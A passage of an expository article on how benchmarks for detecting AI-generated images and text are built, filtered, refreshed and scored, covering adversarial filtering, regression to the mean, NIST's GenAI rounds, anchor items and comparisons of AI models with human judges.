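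After filtering, the accuracy of a model that saw both sentences fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, and people's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%. The filter probably deleted some items that were easy for legitimate reasons, a limitation that Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge.

Adversarial filtering can delete valid items along with flawed ones, and this problem is worse in tests of fakes. SNLI asks how two sentences are related, so any cue that works with only one sentence is a shortcut. But AFLite, which removes items that simple classifiers label correctly, would delete a fake for a generator artifact such as a sixth finger, which is real evidence of origin, as readily as for a dataset artifact such as an unusual file format. It is safer to match the real and fake items on features such as file format first and filter afterwards.

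### How filtering changes scores and rankings

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined how filtering affects comparisons between models. They applied AFLite to four language tests, basing the filter on each of 18 models in turn, and scored all 18 models on every filtered version. Filtering with stronger models generally produced harder tests. On MNLI, a test similar to SNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

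After filtering with strong models, scores on MNLI and SNLI ranged from about 35% to 45%, just above chance. When scores are this close together, a few items can change the ranking. For example, if 1,000 items remain and a model scores 40%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another. The rankings did change considerably from one filter to another. On the other two tests, where scores stayed further above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied.

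Filtering was also unfair to models related to the filter. When Phang and colleagues scored a model on items filtered with the same base model, it usually fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. HellaSwag is a partial exception because BERT was the filter and still came first. Its competitors in 2019 were perhaps weaker.

Human annotators had often disagreed on the items that survived filtering, so some may have been ambiguous or mislabelled. In tests of fakes, labels usually come from records of each item's origin, but those records can be wrong, and filtering concentrates the mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 supposed fakes are really photographs. A detector that catches 95% of fakes and flags 5% of photographs would miss 495 of the true fakes and call 95 of the mislabelled photographs real. If the test's builders keep only the items the detector called real, the share of "fakes"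 that are really photographs rises from one in a hundred to about one in six.

### Difficulty and validity

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting items on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. One of their objections is that filtering rewards models for making different mistakes from the model used to select the items, even if they don't make fewer.

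Suppose Detector A is right on 95% of 10,000 items, and the builders keep the 500 it gets wrong. Detectors B and C are each right on 90% of the original items. B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, while C was trained on the same data as A and makes most of the same mistakes.

| | Accuracy on all 10,000 items | Accuracy on the 500 kept items |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95% | 0% |
| Detector B | 90% | about 90% |
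| Detector C | 90% | perhaps 20% |

The best detector comes last on the filtered test, and two equally accurate detectors end up 70 points apart.

Bowman and Dahl also object that filtering can stop a test from measuring skills the filtering model already has. If Detector A catches every fake with a malformed hand, filtering removes all of those fakes from the test. A later detector that can't recognise malformed hands would then lose no marks, even if such fakes were still common outside the test.

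The main argument for filtering is that it removes trivial cues. Bowman and Dahl accept that it can do this, and the SNLI results support it. But the builders can get much of this benefit without making the filtered set their only test. They can examine the deleted items, find what made them predictable, and correct any dataset artifact throughout the collection. The remaining easy fakes would then be easy because of how the generator made them.

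### Regression to the mean

When the filter is a panel of people, luck affects which items survive. Suppose every fake in a pool has a true detection rate of 70%, meaning that 70% of all potential judges would catch it. Ten pilot judges see each fake, and the builders keep those that five or fewer of them catch. The chance that a given fake survives is

P(X ≤ 5) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 5

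which is about 15%. From 1,000 fakes, the builders would keep about 150. On average, the pilot judges caught these survivors only 46% of the time, so the builders seem to have found a set of fakes that fool most people. But new judges would catch 70% of them, because the survivors were never any harder than the rest. They just happened to meet pilot judges who missed them.

Items chosen for extreme scores got those scores partly by luck, so their scores tend to move closer to the average with new judges. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

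In a real pool, some fakes are harder than others, so a filter does find hard items but exaggerates how hard they are. If the true detection rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for proportions, then the best estimate for one fake is

expected true rate = w × pilot rate + (1 − w) × pool average

where w = n / (n + s). Here n is the number of pilot judges, and s is larger when the fakes are more alike in difficulty. If the true rates have an average of 70% and a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, s is 10. For a fake that four out of ten judges caught, w is one half and the best estimate is 55%. If 40 out of 100 judges had caught it, the estimate would be 43%.

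*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found this effect in ImageNet-v2, a remake of a well-known image-recognition test. Its makers wanted the new images to be as easy to recognise as the originals, so they selected them by how often annotators agreed that the picture matched its label, with about ten annotators for each image. By this measure the new images were slightly easier, with 73% agreement compared with 71% for the originals.

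Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new annotators. Agreement was 80.7% for the new images and 85.2% for the originals. Both figures were higher than before, probably because they had screened annotators more carefully, but agreement was now 4.5 points lower for the new images, when previously it had been two points higher. Image-recognition models had scored 11.7 points lower on ImageNet-v2 than on the original, and Engstrom and colleagues' correction for the selection effect accounted for all but 3.6 of those points.

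The remedy is to measure difficulty with judges who had no part in choosing the items. If recruiting a second panel is too expensive, builders can randomly split the pilot answers, using half to select items and half to estimate their difficulty. Detectors need a similar precaution because rerunning a detector would usually give the same answers, so it can't show how much of an item's difficulty is peculiar to that detector. Phang and colleagues therefore recommend testing a wide range of models and not measuring a filtered test's difficulty with the model that filtered it.

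### Hand-picked portraits

Adrien Pavão's experiment, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, used 120 deliberately difficult pictures of men and women. The real ones were a random selection from a web collection, with celebrities and poor-quality images removed. For the fakes, Pavão gave the captions of real photographs to Midjourney 7, ran each prompt several times, and picked the most realistic results by eye.

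Participants were right 54% of the time. They called 51.8% of the fakes and 44.2% of the real photographs fake, which gives a d' of about 0.19. Pavão chose the images himself, without using the participants' answers, so regression to the mean did not distort their average score. The score is a reasonable estimate of accuracy for these images and these participants, most of whom came through personal networks, social media and professional contacts.

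The title's claim is much broader. Pavão defends his selection by pointing out that people who share AI portraits also tend to choose their best results. Kamali and colleagues compared chosen images with unselected ones from the same prompts and found that selection matters. But nobody knows how carefully the average person chooses, and many people share AI images without trying to pass them off as photographs. The 54% figure therefore describes carefully selected portraits from one generator, and is much weaker evidence about the AI images people usually see.

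Accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%. With about 39 answers per image, luck alone would produce a range of roughly 34% to 74%, so some images were harder than others. Still, the image with 26% accuracy is probably less deceptive than its score suggests. Anyone who built a test from the lowest-scoring images would need new participants to measure its difficulty.

### The Chameleon images

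Yan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection*, used a panel of annotators to build Chameleon, an image set for testing detectors. They collected more than 150,000 AI images from sites where people share AI art, then removed duplicates, small images and unsuitable content. Two annotators independently judged each remaining image, and the researchers kept only those that both mistook for real photographs. The final set has 11,170 AI images and 14,863 real photographs.

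Yan and colleagues describe the fakes as having passed a human "Turing Test", but only two judges saw each image. In the pool from the earlier example, with an average detection rate of 70% and s equal to 10, new judges would catch about 58% of the fakes that two pilot judges had missed. Chameleon's true figure could be higher or lower, and they report no test with new judges.

The instructions may also have made it easier for annotators to call an image real. They labelled each image "real" or "AI-generated" according to whether a camera could have taken it. Annotators who suspected that AI had made an image could therefore still label it "real" if they thought a camera could have taken it.

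The detectors weren't used to choose the images, so their scores don't have this problem. Nine existing detectors, trained on images from an older generator, ProGAN, had accuracies between 54% and 59%. Always answering "real" would have given 57%. None of the nine caught more than 14% of the fakes.

The detectors' thresholds accounted for part of the difficulty. AIDE, which Yan and colleagues introduced in the same paper, caught 27% of the fakes after training on the GenImage collection, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. That gives a d' of about 1.03, so AIDE could tell real from fake images to some extent, but its threshold for answering "fake" was very high. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) reports that adjusting detectors' thresholds raised their accuracy on Chameleon by up to 10%. For all nine detectors in that study, however, the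 scores of real and fake images overlapped so much that a better threshold could solve only part of the problem.

It is unclear how much the human filter contributed to these failures. Images that fool people don't always fool detectors, as Livernoche and colleagues found with Imagen 3 and Grok 2. Chameleon also differs from older test sets in its sources and image sizes. Running the detectors on the rejected images from the same sites would help separate these explanations. For now, Chameleon can show how detectors handle AI art from around 2024 that two annotators labelled as real. It can't show how often people in general fall for such images or how many ordinary fakes a detector would miss.

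### NIST's two approaches

NIST, the US standards agency, describes on its *GenAI* page a 2026 deepfake evaluation that starts with realistic faces of people who don't exist. NIST selects synthetic images and applies adversarial attacks (changes intended to make detectors fail) while keeping the images highly realistic to human raters. It also swaps faces and bodies and changes the context of pictures.

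The benchmark is meant to test how well detectors perform against a capable opponent. A low score would be a useful warning for a forensic laboratory, since a forger in an important case may well choose the best image and then alter it to evade detection. A social media company could not use the score to estimate what share of its users' fakes a detector would catch. NIST calls the benchmark "operationally relevant", which is fair if the operation involves such forgers. The realism ratings are not detection rates, because they record only how real an image looks. To show that the images fool people, NIST would need new judges and real photographs for comparison.

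NIST's forensic programme takes a different approach. *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* (2026) calls for test data that represent the conditions, content and generators found in actual use, and for compressed and poor-quality files like those that examiners receive. A detector could do well on this kind of test and badly on an adversarial one, so a laboratory would want to know both results.

### Reporting filtered and unfiltered scores

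Builders should report scores on both the filtered items and the full pool (or a random sample of it). As with a mix of generators, the overall hit rate is a weighted average of the hit rates on the kept and removed fakes. If the filter keeps the hardest tenth of the fakes, the hit rate on those fakes has a weight of only one tenth. Two detectors with the same false-alarm rate can therefore rank differently on the filtered items and the full pool.

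| | All fakes | Hardest tenth | Other nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector D | 90% | 40% | 96% |
| Detector E | 80% | 60% | 82% |

A platform whose fakes resemble the full pool should prefer D, which misses half as many as E. A court that mostly sees careful forgeries might prefer E. The platform would choose the wrong detector if it had only the filtered scores, and the court might do so if it had only the unfiltered ones.

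Reporting both scores also helps readers interpret a low result. If a detector catches 85% of the full pool and 30% of the filtered fakes, its weakness is limited to hard cases. If it catches 35% and 30%, it does poorly on this material in general, and the filter explains little of the low score. The unfiltered score still describes only the builders' pool, which may differ from the fakes in circulation.

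Both scores should use the same real items, and builders should publish the false-alarm rate. They should also state who or what filtered the items, how many judges saw each one, and what share was kept. Bowman and Dahl similarly suggest combining regular evaluation on conventional benchmarks with occasional adversarial competitions.

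## Making new items as generators and judges change

Filtering can only select from existing fakes, so a test of current fakes eventually needs new ones. Test builders use four practices that are easy to confuse because people call several of them "dynamic" or "adaptive".

| Practice | What happens | New items? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refresh | Builders add output from recent generators at set times | Yes |
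| Regeneration from a prompt bank | Builders run stored prompts through a new generator | Yes |
| Adaptive item generation | People or programs make items in response to current generators or to current judges' errors | Yes |
| Computerised adaptive testing | Software picks each judge's next item from an existing collection | No |

### Two updates a year

Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human-rights organisation WITNESS maintain MNW, a collection of fakes for testing detectors. They update it every spring and autumn, according to daily.dev's summary of an IEEE Spectrum article. The project's page lists spring 2026 as the latest update.

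*Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's first version, which had 250 images from each of 43 image generators, 10 videos from each of 27 video generators, and 250 clips from each of 40 speech generators. Three altered copies of each speech clip, such as one with background noise, brought the audio total to 40,000. The later *MNW Benchmark Dataset* (Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS) lists more than 15,000 images, up from 10,750.

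Roca and colleagues deliberately use a small number of items per generator, which they argue is enough to assess a detector but not enough to train one. The small number also lets them include generators that work only through a website, where somebody has to collect each picture by hand.

A short calculation supports their preference for many generators over many images. Suppose a test has k generators with m images each, the average hit rate is p, and the hit rates for different generators have a standard deviation of s. If the generators are a random sample of those in use, the standard error of the overall hit rate is

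√(s²/k + p(1 − p)/(km))

In Livernoche and colleagues' test of people, p was about 71% and s was about 13 percentage points. With those values, the standard error for 10,000 images is 6.5 points if the images come from four generators and 2.1 points if they come from 40.

The results for a single generator can still be very imprecise. If a detector catches half of a generator's ten videos, the standard error is 16 percentage points. Roca and colleagues point out that ten videos contain about 1,200 frames, but frames from the same clip look much alike, so they provide far less information than 1,200 separate tests.

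A fixed schedule also delays testing of new generators. With six months between updates, a generator released at a random time waits three months on average to enter the test. OpenAI released GPT-image-2 on 21 April 2026, and Zewde, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Image-2 in the Wild*, gathered examples that people had posted on X in its first week. A popular new generator may justify an extra update.

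Anyone can download MNW, and its makers cannot stop developers from training on it. Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2026), in *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection*, therefore advise buyers not to use it to evaluate commercial detectors. Updates help a little, because a detector whose training ended before an update cannot have learned the new items. MNW also consists almost entirely of fakes, apart from a set of cases that journalists and others had sent to experts for checking. Anyone who wants to measure a false-alarm rate has to find comparable real items, which can introduce dataset artifacts.

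### Stored prompts

Educational testers have long written templates, called item models, that produce many similar questions. One template might ask how far a train travels at a given speed in a given time, with new numbers in each version. In a prompt bank, the prompt stays the same and the generator changes.

Livernoche and colleagues released about three million prompts with OpenFake, each a one-sentence description of a real photograph. When a new generator comes out, a researcher can give it the same prompts to get fakes of the same subjects. If the hit rate then falls, a change of subject is less likely to be the cause.

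Livernoche and colleagues paid about four cents per image to use commercial generators. At that price, 1,000 images cost $40, which most research groups can afford, but running the whole bank would cost about $120,000 per generator.

Stored prompts can go out of date too. Most of the photographs that OpenFake's prompts are based on date from 2014 to 2021, and Livernoche and colleagues acknowledge that they lean towards Western subjects. New generators may also have abilities that old prompts rarely test. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026), which covers GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2, reports clear progress in how well such models render text. A prompt bank with few posters, receipts or screenshots would largely miss this improvement.

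Regenerating the fakes leaves the real photographs unchanged. OpenFake's real photographs are public, so general-purpose AI models may have memorised some of them. Builders therefore need to add new photographs of known origin whenever they regenerate the fakes.

### Items made to fool a detector

For *Adversarial NLI* (2020), Nie, Williams and colleagues created new test items by asking people to write sentences that would lead a strong language model to misjudge how two texts were related. Other people checked the answers. The researchers then trained a stronger model and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. Dynabench, a public platform that Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, extended the method to other tasks, including question answering and hate-speech detection.

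OpenFake Arena applies the same idea to images:

1. The game shows the player a prompt from OpenFake's bank.
2. The player makes a matching image with any generator or editing tool and uploads it.
3. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a text, checks that the image matches the prompt.
4. A detector trained on OpenFake judges the image. If it answers "real", the player earns a point and the image joins the benchmark.

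Livernoche and colleagues periodically review submissions and retrain the detector on the new data, so an approach that fools it now may fail later. They do not report how many images the game has accepted.

Neither automatic check establishes that an image is fake. If someone uploads a real photograph that fits the prompt, the detector's correct answer counts as an error, and the photograph enters the benchmark as a fake. Even a few such uploads could matter because, as with filtering, mislabelled items are concentrated among the detector's apparent errors. Suppose people uploaded 990 fakes and 10 photographs. If the detector recognised all the photographs but missed 13.5% of the fakes, as it did on social media, the game would accept about 134 fakes and 10 photographs. The periodic reviews therefore need to check where the images came from as well as how they look.

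Livernoche and colleagues write that the accepted images join the benchmark, while Mila's *Unmasking deepfakes with AI* says that they join the training data. Both uses are sensible, as long as no image is used both to train a detector and to test it. Dividing the images by player would be safer, since one person's images may have a lot in common.

A commercial contest described in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) runs much faster, refreshing its set of challenges about every four hours. Some participants earn rewards for supplying fakes and others for detecting them. The authors work for BitMind, whose detector draws on the contest's data and winning designs. On images from generators that an older version of the detector had not trained on, a November version had an AUC of 0.842 and a later version had 0.902. On videos, the AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.936.

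This is good evidence that updating helps, but weaker evidence that the newer detector can handle generators it has never seen. The old version had not trained on the generators in that test, but the later version may have trained on some of them. A four-hour cycle also leaves no time to test the items on people.

### NIST's three rounds

NIST's 2024 pilot study set teams building generators against teams building detectors. Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, report that 172 entities registered but only six generator teams and 11 detector teams took part, some in both roles. The generators had to summarise about 25 news articles on a topic in at most 250 words. NIST mixed their summaries with human ones, and the detectors scored each summary from 0 (human) to 1 (AI).

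NIST generated all the AI summaries in the first round with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The second test set added 27 submissions from the six generator teams, and the third added 21 from three of those teams. Each test set kept the summaries from earlier rounds. The table includes the win rates from Lee and Iyer (2025), *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*.

| Round | Detector teams | Detector submissions | AI summaries | Human summaries | Detectors' win rate |
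|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 50 | 64 | 40 | 52% |
| 2 | 8 | 137 | 430 | 100 | 56% |
| 3 | 7, including NIST | 161 | 1,503 | 180 | 76% |

A detector won against a generator if its AUC was above 0.5 and its average squared error on the AI summaries was below 0.25, which is the error from giving every AI summary a score of 0.5. This is a low bar, because a detector that gave almost every text a score near 1 could win with an AUC of 0.51 while wrongly flagging nearly all the human writers' texts as AI.

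Iyer and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that detectors generally improved, which is plausible. One team entered a single detector in each round, and its AUC on GPT-4's summaries rose from 0.938 in the first round to 0.997 in the third. But the overall win rate could have risen for other reasons. Five of the 11 original teams had left by the third round, and they may have had weaker detectors. The win rate also counts submissions, not teams, and one team made 92 of the 161 submissions in that round. Another team's four submissions had AUCs identical to four decimal places against two generators, so they were probably close variants of one system.

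Some generators fooled most of the detectors, while a few detectors caught the output of nearly all the generators. The difficulty of GPT-4's summaries depended greatly on the detector. In the third round, one detector had an AUC of 0.46 on them and another had 0.997. The better detector did about as well against at least 25 other generator submissions.

A generator that fools a detector completely can still be easy to detect. One detector's AUC was 0.008 on ten summaries from a generator team, which means it nearly always gave them lower scores than the human summaries. Reversing its scores would have identified that generator's summaries almost perfectly. In its plan for the next challenge, NIST (2026) therefore treats an AUC close to 0.5 as the best result for a generator.

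### Prompters and live conversation

The 2026 challenge adds a third role, the prompter. For each topic, a prompter writes one prompt for an accurate text and another for a misleading text that the public would find believable. Generators turn these prompts into texts. Detectors then estimate how likely each text is to be AI-made and what share of the public would believe its main message.

The new role lets researchers study a text's origin separately from whether it deceives, since AI writes both accurate and misleading texts. To separate the two fully, as Spitale and colleagues did with tweets, NIST would also need misleading texts written by people. NIST also plans to check the predicted believability scores against human judgements, which matters because a program's prediction of what people believe is weak evidence that they were deceived.

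Prompts can change the result even when the model stays the same. In the live Turing test that Jones and Bergen reported in 2025, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its prompt told it to adopt a humanlike persona, and 36% of the time when a shorter prompt gave it no persona. A test that records only the model's name therefore omits the prompt, which can greatly affect the result.

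The live Turing test is the extreme case of adaptive item generation, because every conversation is made for one judge. Nobody can memorise the items beforehand, although interrogators can learn which questions work and tell each other. The results still become outdated, since they come from particular models, prompts and people.

Live testing also takes a lot of time. Each conversation yields only one verdict, so at five minutes a round, 300 verdicts take 25 hours of the interrogators' time and another 25 hours from the people they talk to. Reused transcripts, such as those in Inverse Turing Bench, go out of date like any other fixed items.

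### Choosing among existing items

Computerised adaptive testing saves time by avoiding questions that are far too easy or too hard for the candidate. The NCLEX, the US licensing examination for nurses, works this way. After each answer, software updates its estimate of the candidate's ability and selects the next question from a bank to suit that estimate.

In the simplest model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the person's ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

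P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

An item provides P(1 − P) units of information about a person's ability θ, where P is the person's chance of getting the item right. That is 0.25 if the chance is 50% and 0.09 if it is 90%, so 36 items at 50% provide as much information as 100 items at 90%.

The model needs to be adapted for a test with only two answers, because someone who guesses will be right half the time. The software also has to present both real and fake items and estimate sensitivity and criterion separately. If a builder solves these problems, adaptive testing could shorten a test of people considerably, but it would not make the test more current. A test that draws on a bank of fakes from 2024 would still measure only how well people recognise fakes from 2024. Builders would also have to test every new fake on many people to establish its difficulty before the software could use it.

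### A cycle that builders could follow

These methods work best together. A builder could use the following cycle:

1. Estimate how much people use each current generator, and sample generators accordingly. Images that people openly label, like those Zewde and colleagues collected, are one source of evidence, but people who want to deceive won't label theirs. Posts that fact-checkers have flagged give another partial view. Every generator should supply enough items for its own hit rate, so that users can reweight the results later.
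2. Give all the generators the same prompts, matched to recent real items. If a generator refuses a prompt or can't handle it, leave out the corresponding items from the other generators too. In NIST's pilot, GPT-3.5 could summarise only 27 of the 45 topics because the source articles were too long for it. Record how many attempts each item took.
3. Check the origin records, and process real and fake items in the same way. Remove items with the wrong subject, but keep fakes with visible flaws if such flaws are common in that generator's output.
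4. Try the items on people and detectors that had no part in choosing them. With 40 people per item, the standard error of an item's hit rate is at most about eight points, which is enough to find very easy or very hard items but not to rank similar ones.
5. Release the version with its date, the generators' versions and the settings. Publish some of the items and keep the others private.
6. Retire items when they leak or when hardly anyone uses their generator any more. Keep some items unchanged as anchor items, so that scores from different versions can be compared.

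The length of the cycle should depend on how much the results would change. If a new generator takes a share v of the fakes in circulation, replacing fakes that judges caught at rate h₁ with ones they catch at rate h₂, the overall hit rate changes by

v(h₂ − h₁)

Suppose a new generator soon accounts for 10% of fakes and, in a small pilot, people catch 40% of its output, compared with 80% of the fakes it replaced. The overall hit rate falls by four points, which may justify updating the test early. If the generator accounts for only 1% of fakes, the hit rate falls by 0.4 points, and the builder can wait.

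Planned cycles can be delayed. NIST's February 2026 plan scheduled a trial run for May and the main phases for July to October. NIST's page for the challenge later listed the trial run for September and gave no dates for the main phases.

### Problems with a moving test

Items made to fool one detector may be easy for people, and OpenFake Arena has no step in which people judge the accepted images. The images may also be easy for a different detector, as the results for GPT-4's summaries suggest. This is not a problem if the builder wants to find and repair weaknesses in the original detector, but the accepted images do not show how often fakes deceive people, and they are not a representative sample of what detectors miss. Using several detectors with different designs would reduce the dependence on one system's weaknesses, but measuring how often fakes deceive people requires a panel of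 people.

Contributors also tend to repeat whatever works. Arena's leaderboard gives a player a point for each success, so someone who finds a weakness has a reason to use it again. In NIST's pilot, one generator team made most of the second-round submissions. A large number of items can then contain little independent information. If one player contributes m images, and r is the average correlation between detectors' errors on them, those images are worth about

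m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 50 images and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Builders can limit how many items they accept from each contributor, or reward people for finding different kinds of error. They should report the number of contributors as well as the number of items.

Cost and legal terms affect which generators a test covers. Stable Diffusion models, which anyone can download and run, supplied 56% of OpenFake's fakes, while Midjourney 7 supplied 0.4%. Livernoche and colleagues reduce the imbalance in their test set by taking similar numbers of images from most generators. They also had to release some images under a non-commercial licence because several companies restrict how their generators' output may be used. At NIST, staff need legal and security approval before using outside software to make test data, and Lee and Iyer wanted more of the leading models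 to take part. Test makers should state when they leave out a widely used generator, because adding more images from free generators will not make up for the omission.

The most serious objection is that repeatedly changing a test makes its scores hard to compare. The rise in NIST's win rate from 52% to 76% could reflect better detectors, easier items or different participants. The pilot allows a fairer comparison because all three test sets include the first 104 summaries. NIST could calculate each team's results on those alone, though by the third round the remaining teams had already had two chances to work on them.

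## Comparing scores across years and between people and machines

If the hit rate on a test falls from 80% in the 2024 version to 60% in the 2026 version, the two scores alone can't show why. The fakes may have become harder to detect, or the second group of judges may have been less suspicious or less attentive than the first. The second group may even have been more skilled, if the fakes improved by more than the judges did.

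Anchor items solve part of this problem. The builders mix some of the 2024 items, unchanged, into the 2026 version. Both groups of judges then see the same fakes, so a different hit rate on those fakes points to a difference between the judges. The anchors also need to include real items so that the builders can tell whether the false-alarm rate changed.

### What the earlier judges would have caught

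The formula that adaptive tests use to choose questions can also link two versions of a test. Testing specialists call it the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. For hit rates, the model can be written as

ln[h / (1 − h)] = θ − b

Here h is the hit rate, and θ and b are again the judge's ability and the fake's difficulty. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a catch, which are 0 at a hit rate of 50% and positive above that.

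Suppose judges in 2024 catch 85% of the anchor fakes. Judges in 2026 catch 90% of the same anchors and 60% of the new fakes. Both groups wrongly flag 20% of the real anchors. The builders can then estimate how the 2024 judges would have done on the new fakes:

1. On the anchors, the log-odds were ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.735 in 2024 and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.197 in 2026.
2. If the anchors are as difficult as before, the judges' ability has risen by the difference, which is 0.46.
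3. On the new fakes, the log-odds for the 2026 judges are ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405.
4. The 2024 judges would have had log-odds 0.46 lower, or about −0.06, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 49%.

The raw scores fell by 25 percentage points, from 85% to 60%. If the judges' ability had stayed constant, the scores would have fallen by 36 points, to 49%, so the judges' improvement hid part of the increase in difficulty. Subtracting the judges' five-point gain on the anchors from 60% gives 55%, which is too high because the same gain in ability adds more percentage points to a hit rate near 50% than to one near 90%.

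The estimate of 49% is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 41% to 56% if each of the three hit rates comes from 1,000 independent answers. The Rasch model describes one judge facing one fake, so applying it to group averages is an approximation. A full analysis would use the individual answers. Replacing the Rasch model with the bell curves that d' assumes gives nearly the same estimate, about 50%.

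### When the anchors mislead

Now suppose the same hit rates, but with a false-alarm rate on the real anchors that rose from 20% to 27.5%. The log-odds shift is still 0.46, but d' on the anchors is 1.88 in both years, so the judges have become more suspicious but no better at telling fakes from photographs. The 2024 judges would still have caught only about half of the new fakes, because they were less inclined to answer "fake". It would be a mistake to conclude that people had learned to spot fakes, and a test with only fake anchors could not reveal that mistake.

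The calculation also assumes that the anchors haven't become easier or harder. Testing specialists call such a change item parameter drift. Suppose the anchors come from a generator that garbled lettering, and news stories made this flaw famous. Judges in 2026 might catch 90% of the anchors only because they know to read the shop signs in the background. If the new fakes have clean lettering, that knowledge doesn't help, and the 2024 judges would have caught 60% of them, just as the 2026 judges did. The estimate of 49% for the 2024 judges would then be 11 points too low. Drift can also hide a real gain in skill if people forget about an old flaw and the anchors become harder.

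Anchors from several generators make drift easier to notice. Suppose the 2024 judges caught 85% of the anchors from each of three generators, while the 2026 judges catch 86%, 87% and 97%. The average is again 90%, but most of the gain comes from one generator. Without that generator's anchors, the average shift in log-odds is 0.12, and the estimate for the 2024 judges rises to 57%. Whether to drop them is a matter of judgement, since people may have learned something general that happens to help most with that generator. Builders should publish the estimate with and without those anchors.

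Anchors matter less for downloadable detectors, which researchers can rerun unchanged, but they are still useful for commercial ones, which companies can update without telling anyone.

### Testing detectors on the next generators

Developers often retrain their detectors, so a buyer also needs to know how a detector will cope with generators that come out before its next update. A test that uses one fixed division into training and test images can't measure this over time. Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025), in *AI-GenBench*, replay the history of image generators to measure it. They collected 5,000 images from each of 36 generators released between 2017 and 2024, along with an equal number of real photographs. They put the generators in order of release and divided them into nine groups of four. The test then proceeds as follows:

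1. Train a detector on images from the oldest group and on real photographs.
2. Test it on other images from that group, and on images from the next group, which it has never seen.
3. Add the next group to the training images, train the detector again, and test it on the group after that.
4. Continue until the detector has trained on all nine groups.

The main score, Next Period, is the average AUC on the next group of generators. The Past Period score covers generators the detector has already trained on. Every developer must use the same training images, so a detector can't score higher just because its developer had more data.

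The researchers' own best detector, built on a general-purpose vision model called DINOv2, had an average Next Period AUC of 0.942. Scores fell sharply when detectors trained on generators up to June 2022 were tested on the first Stable Diffusion models. An earlier group of generators that included Glide and Latent Diffusion caused a smaller drop. Both groups introduced new kinds of generator, so changes in technology seem to matter more than the passage of time.

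A follow-up by Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, reports that the DINOv2 detector averaged 0.993 on past generators and 0.946 on those from the next period. This means the chance that it ranked a random photograph as more fake than a random fake rose from 0.7% to 5.4%. A test that used only past generators would have missed this difference. Longer training, with compression like that on social media, raised the next-period score to 0.974.

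The same experiments suggest that old fakes remain useful for training. When the researchers updated the detector using only the latest four generators each time, its Next Period score was 0.917, lower than when it also trained on all the older ones.

The replay only approximates history. DINOv2 dates from 2023, so even the detector meant to have seen nothing later than 2017 benefits from later technology. The steps also differ in length, since one group of generators came out within about a month and another over 20 months. The real photographs come from the same four collections at every step, so the scores don't reflect changes in real photography. The newest generators in the benchmark date from August 2024, so it can't show how much the score of a detector trained on them would drop on fakes from 2026.

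### Nineteen AI models and 1,667 adults

A fair comparison between people and machines also requires that both judge the same items. In the portrait benchmark that Kim and colleagues published in August 2026, 19 general-purpose AI models judged the same portraits as 1,667 adults in the earlier experiment. Each model saw four labelled practice portraits, as the people had, and then judged the test portraits one at a time. Two-thirds of the test portraits were fake, compared with half of the portraits that each person saw, so the researchers reweighted the models' scores to match.

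The researchers tested 14 models in June 2026. The best scored 87.1%, which was not significantly different from the scores of people in their twenties (88.5%) and thirties (87.7%). Four weeks later they tested five newer models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored 92.8%, clearly higher than the young adults. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6% in the main run. Over five more runs with different practice portraits, the two models averaged 92.1% and 91.9%.

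The table shows some of the results. The values of d' and c for adults come from group averages, so they are approximate.

| Judge | Fakes caught | Photographs called fake | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults of all ages | 84.7% | 14.3% | 85.2% | 2.09 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 (June) | 78.8% | 4.5% | 87.1% | 2.42 | +0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | 96.2% | 68.2% | 64.0% | 1.27 | −1.10 |
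| GPT-5.6-sol (July) | 87.1% | 1.5% | 92.8% | 3.13 | +0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July) | 100% | 22.7% | 88.6% | 3.41 | −0.97 |

People's average criterion was near zero in every age group, while many of the models were strongly biased towards one answer. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 fakes but also labelled 15 of the 66 photographs as fake. With a neutral criterion, its d' would correspond to an accuracy of about 96%.

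Fable 5's bias would matter more if fakes were rare. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 portraits were fake, Fable 5 would catch all 50 and wrongly flag about 216 photographs. GPT-5.6-sol would catch about 44 and wrongly flag about 14, but the 14 is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm.

The models' lead in sensitivity is large, but its exact size depends on how d' is calculated. People in their twenties had an average d' of 2.33, but each person judged only ten fakes and ten photographs, so the researchers' correction for perfect scores capped individual d' at 3.38. Pooling the answers of everyone in their twenties removes this cap and gives a d' of 2.41, still well below those of the two July models.

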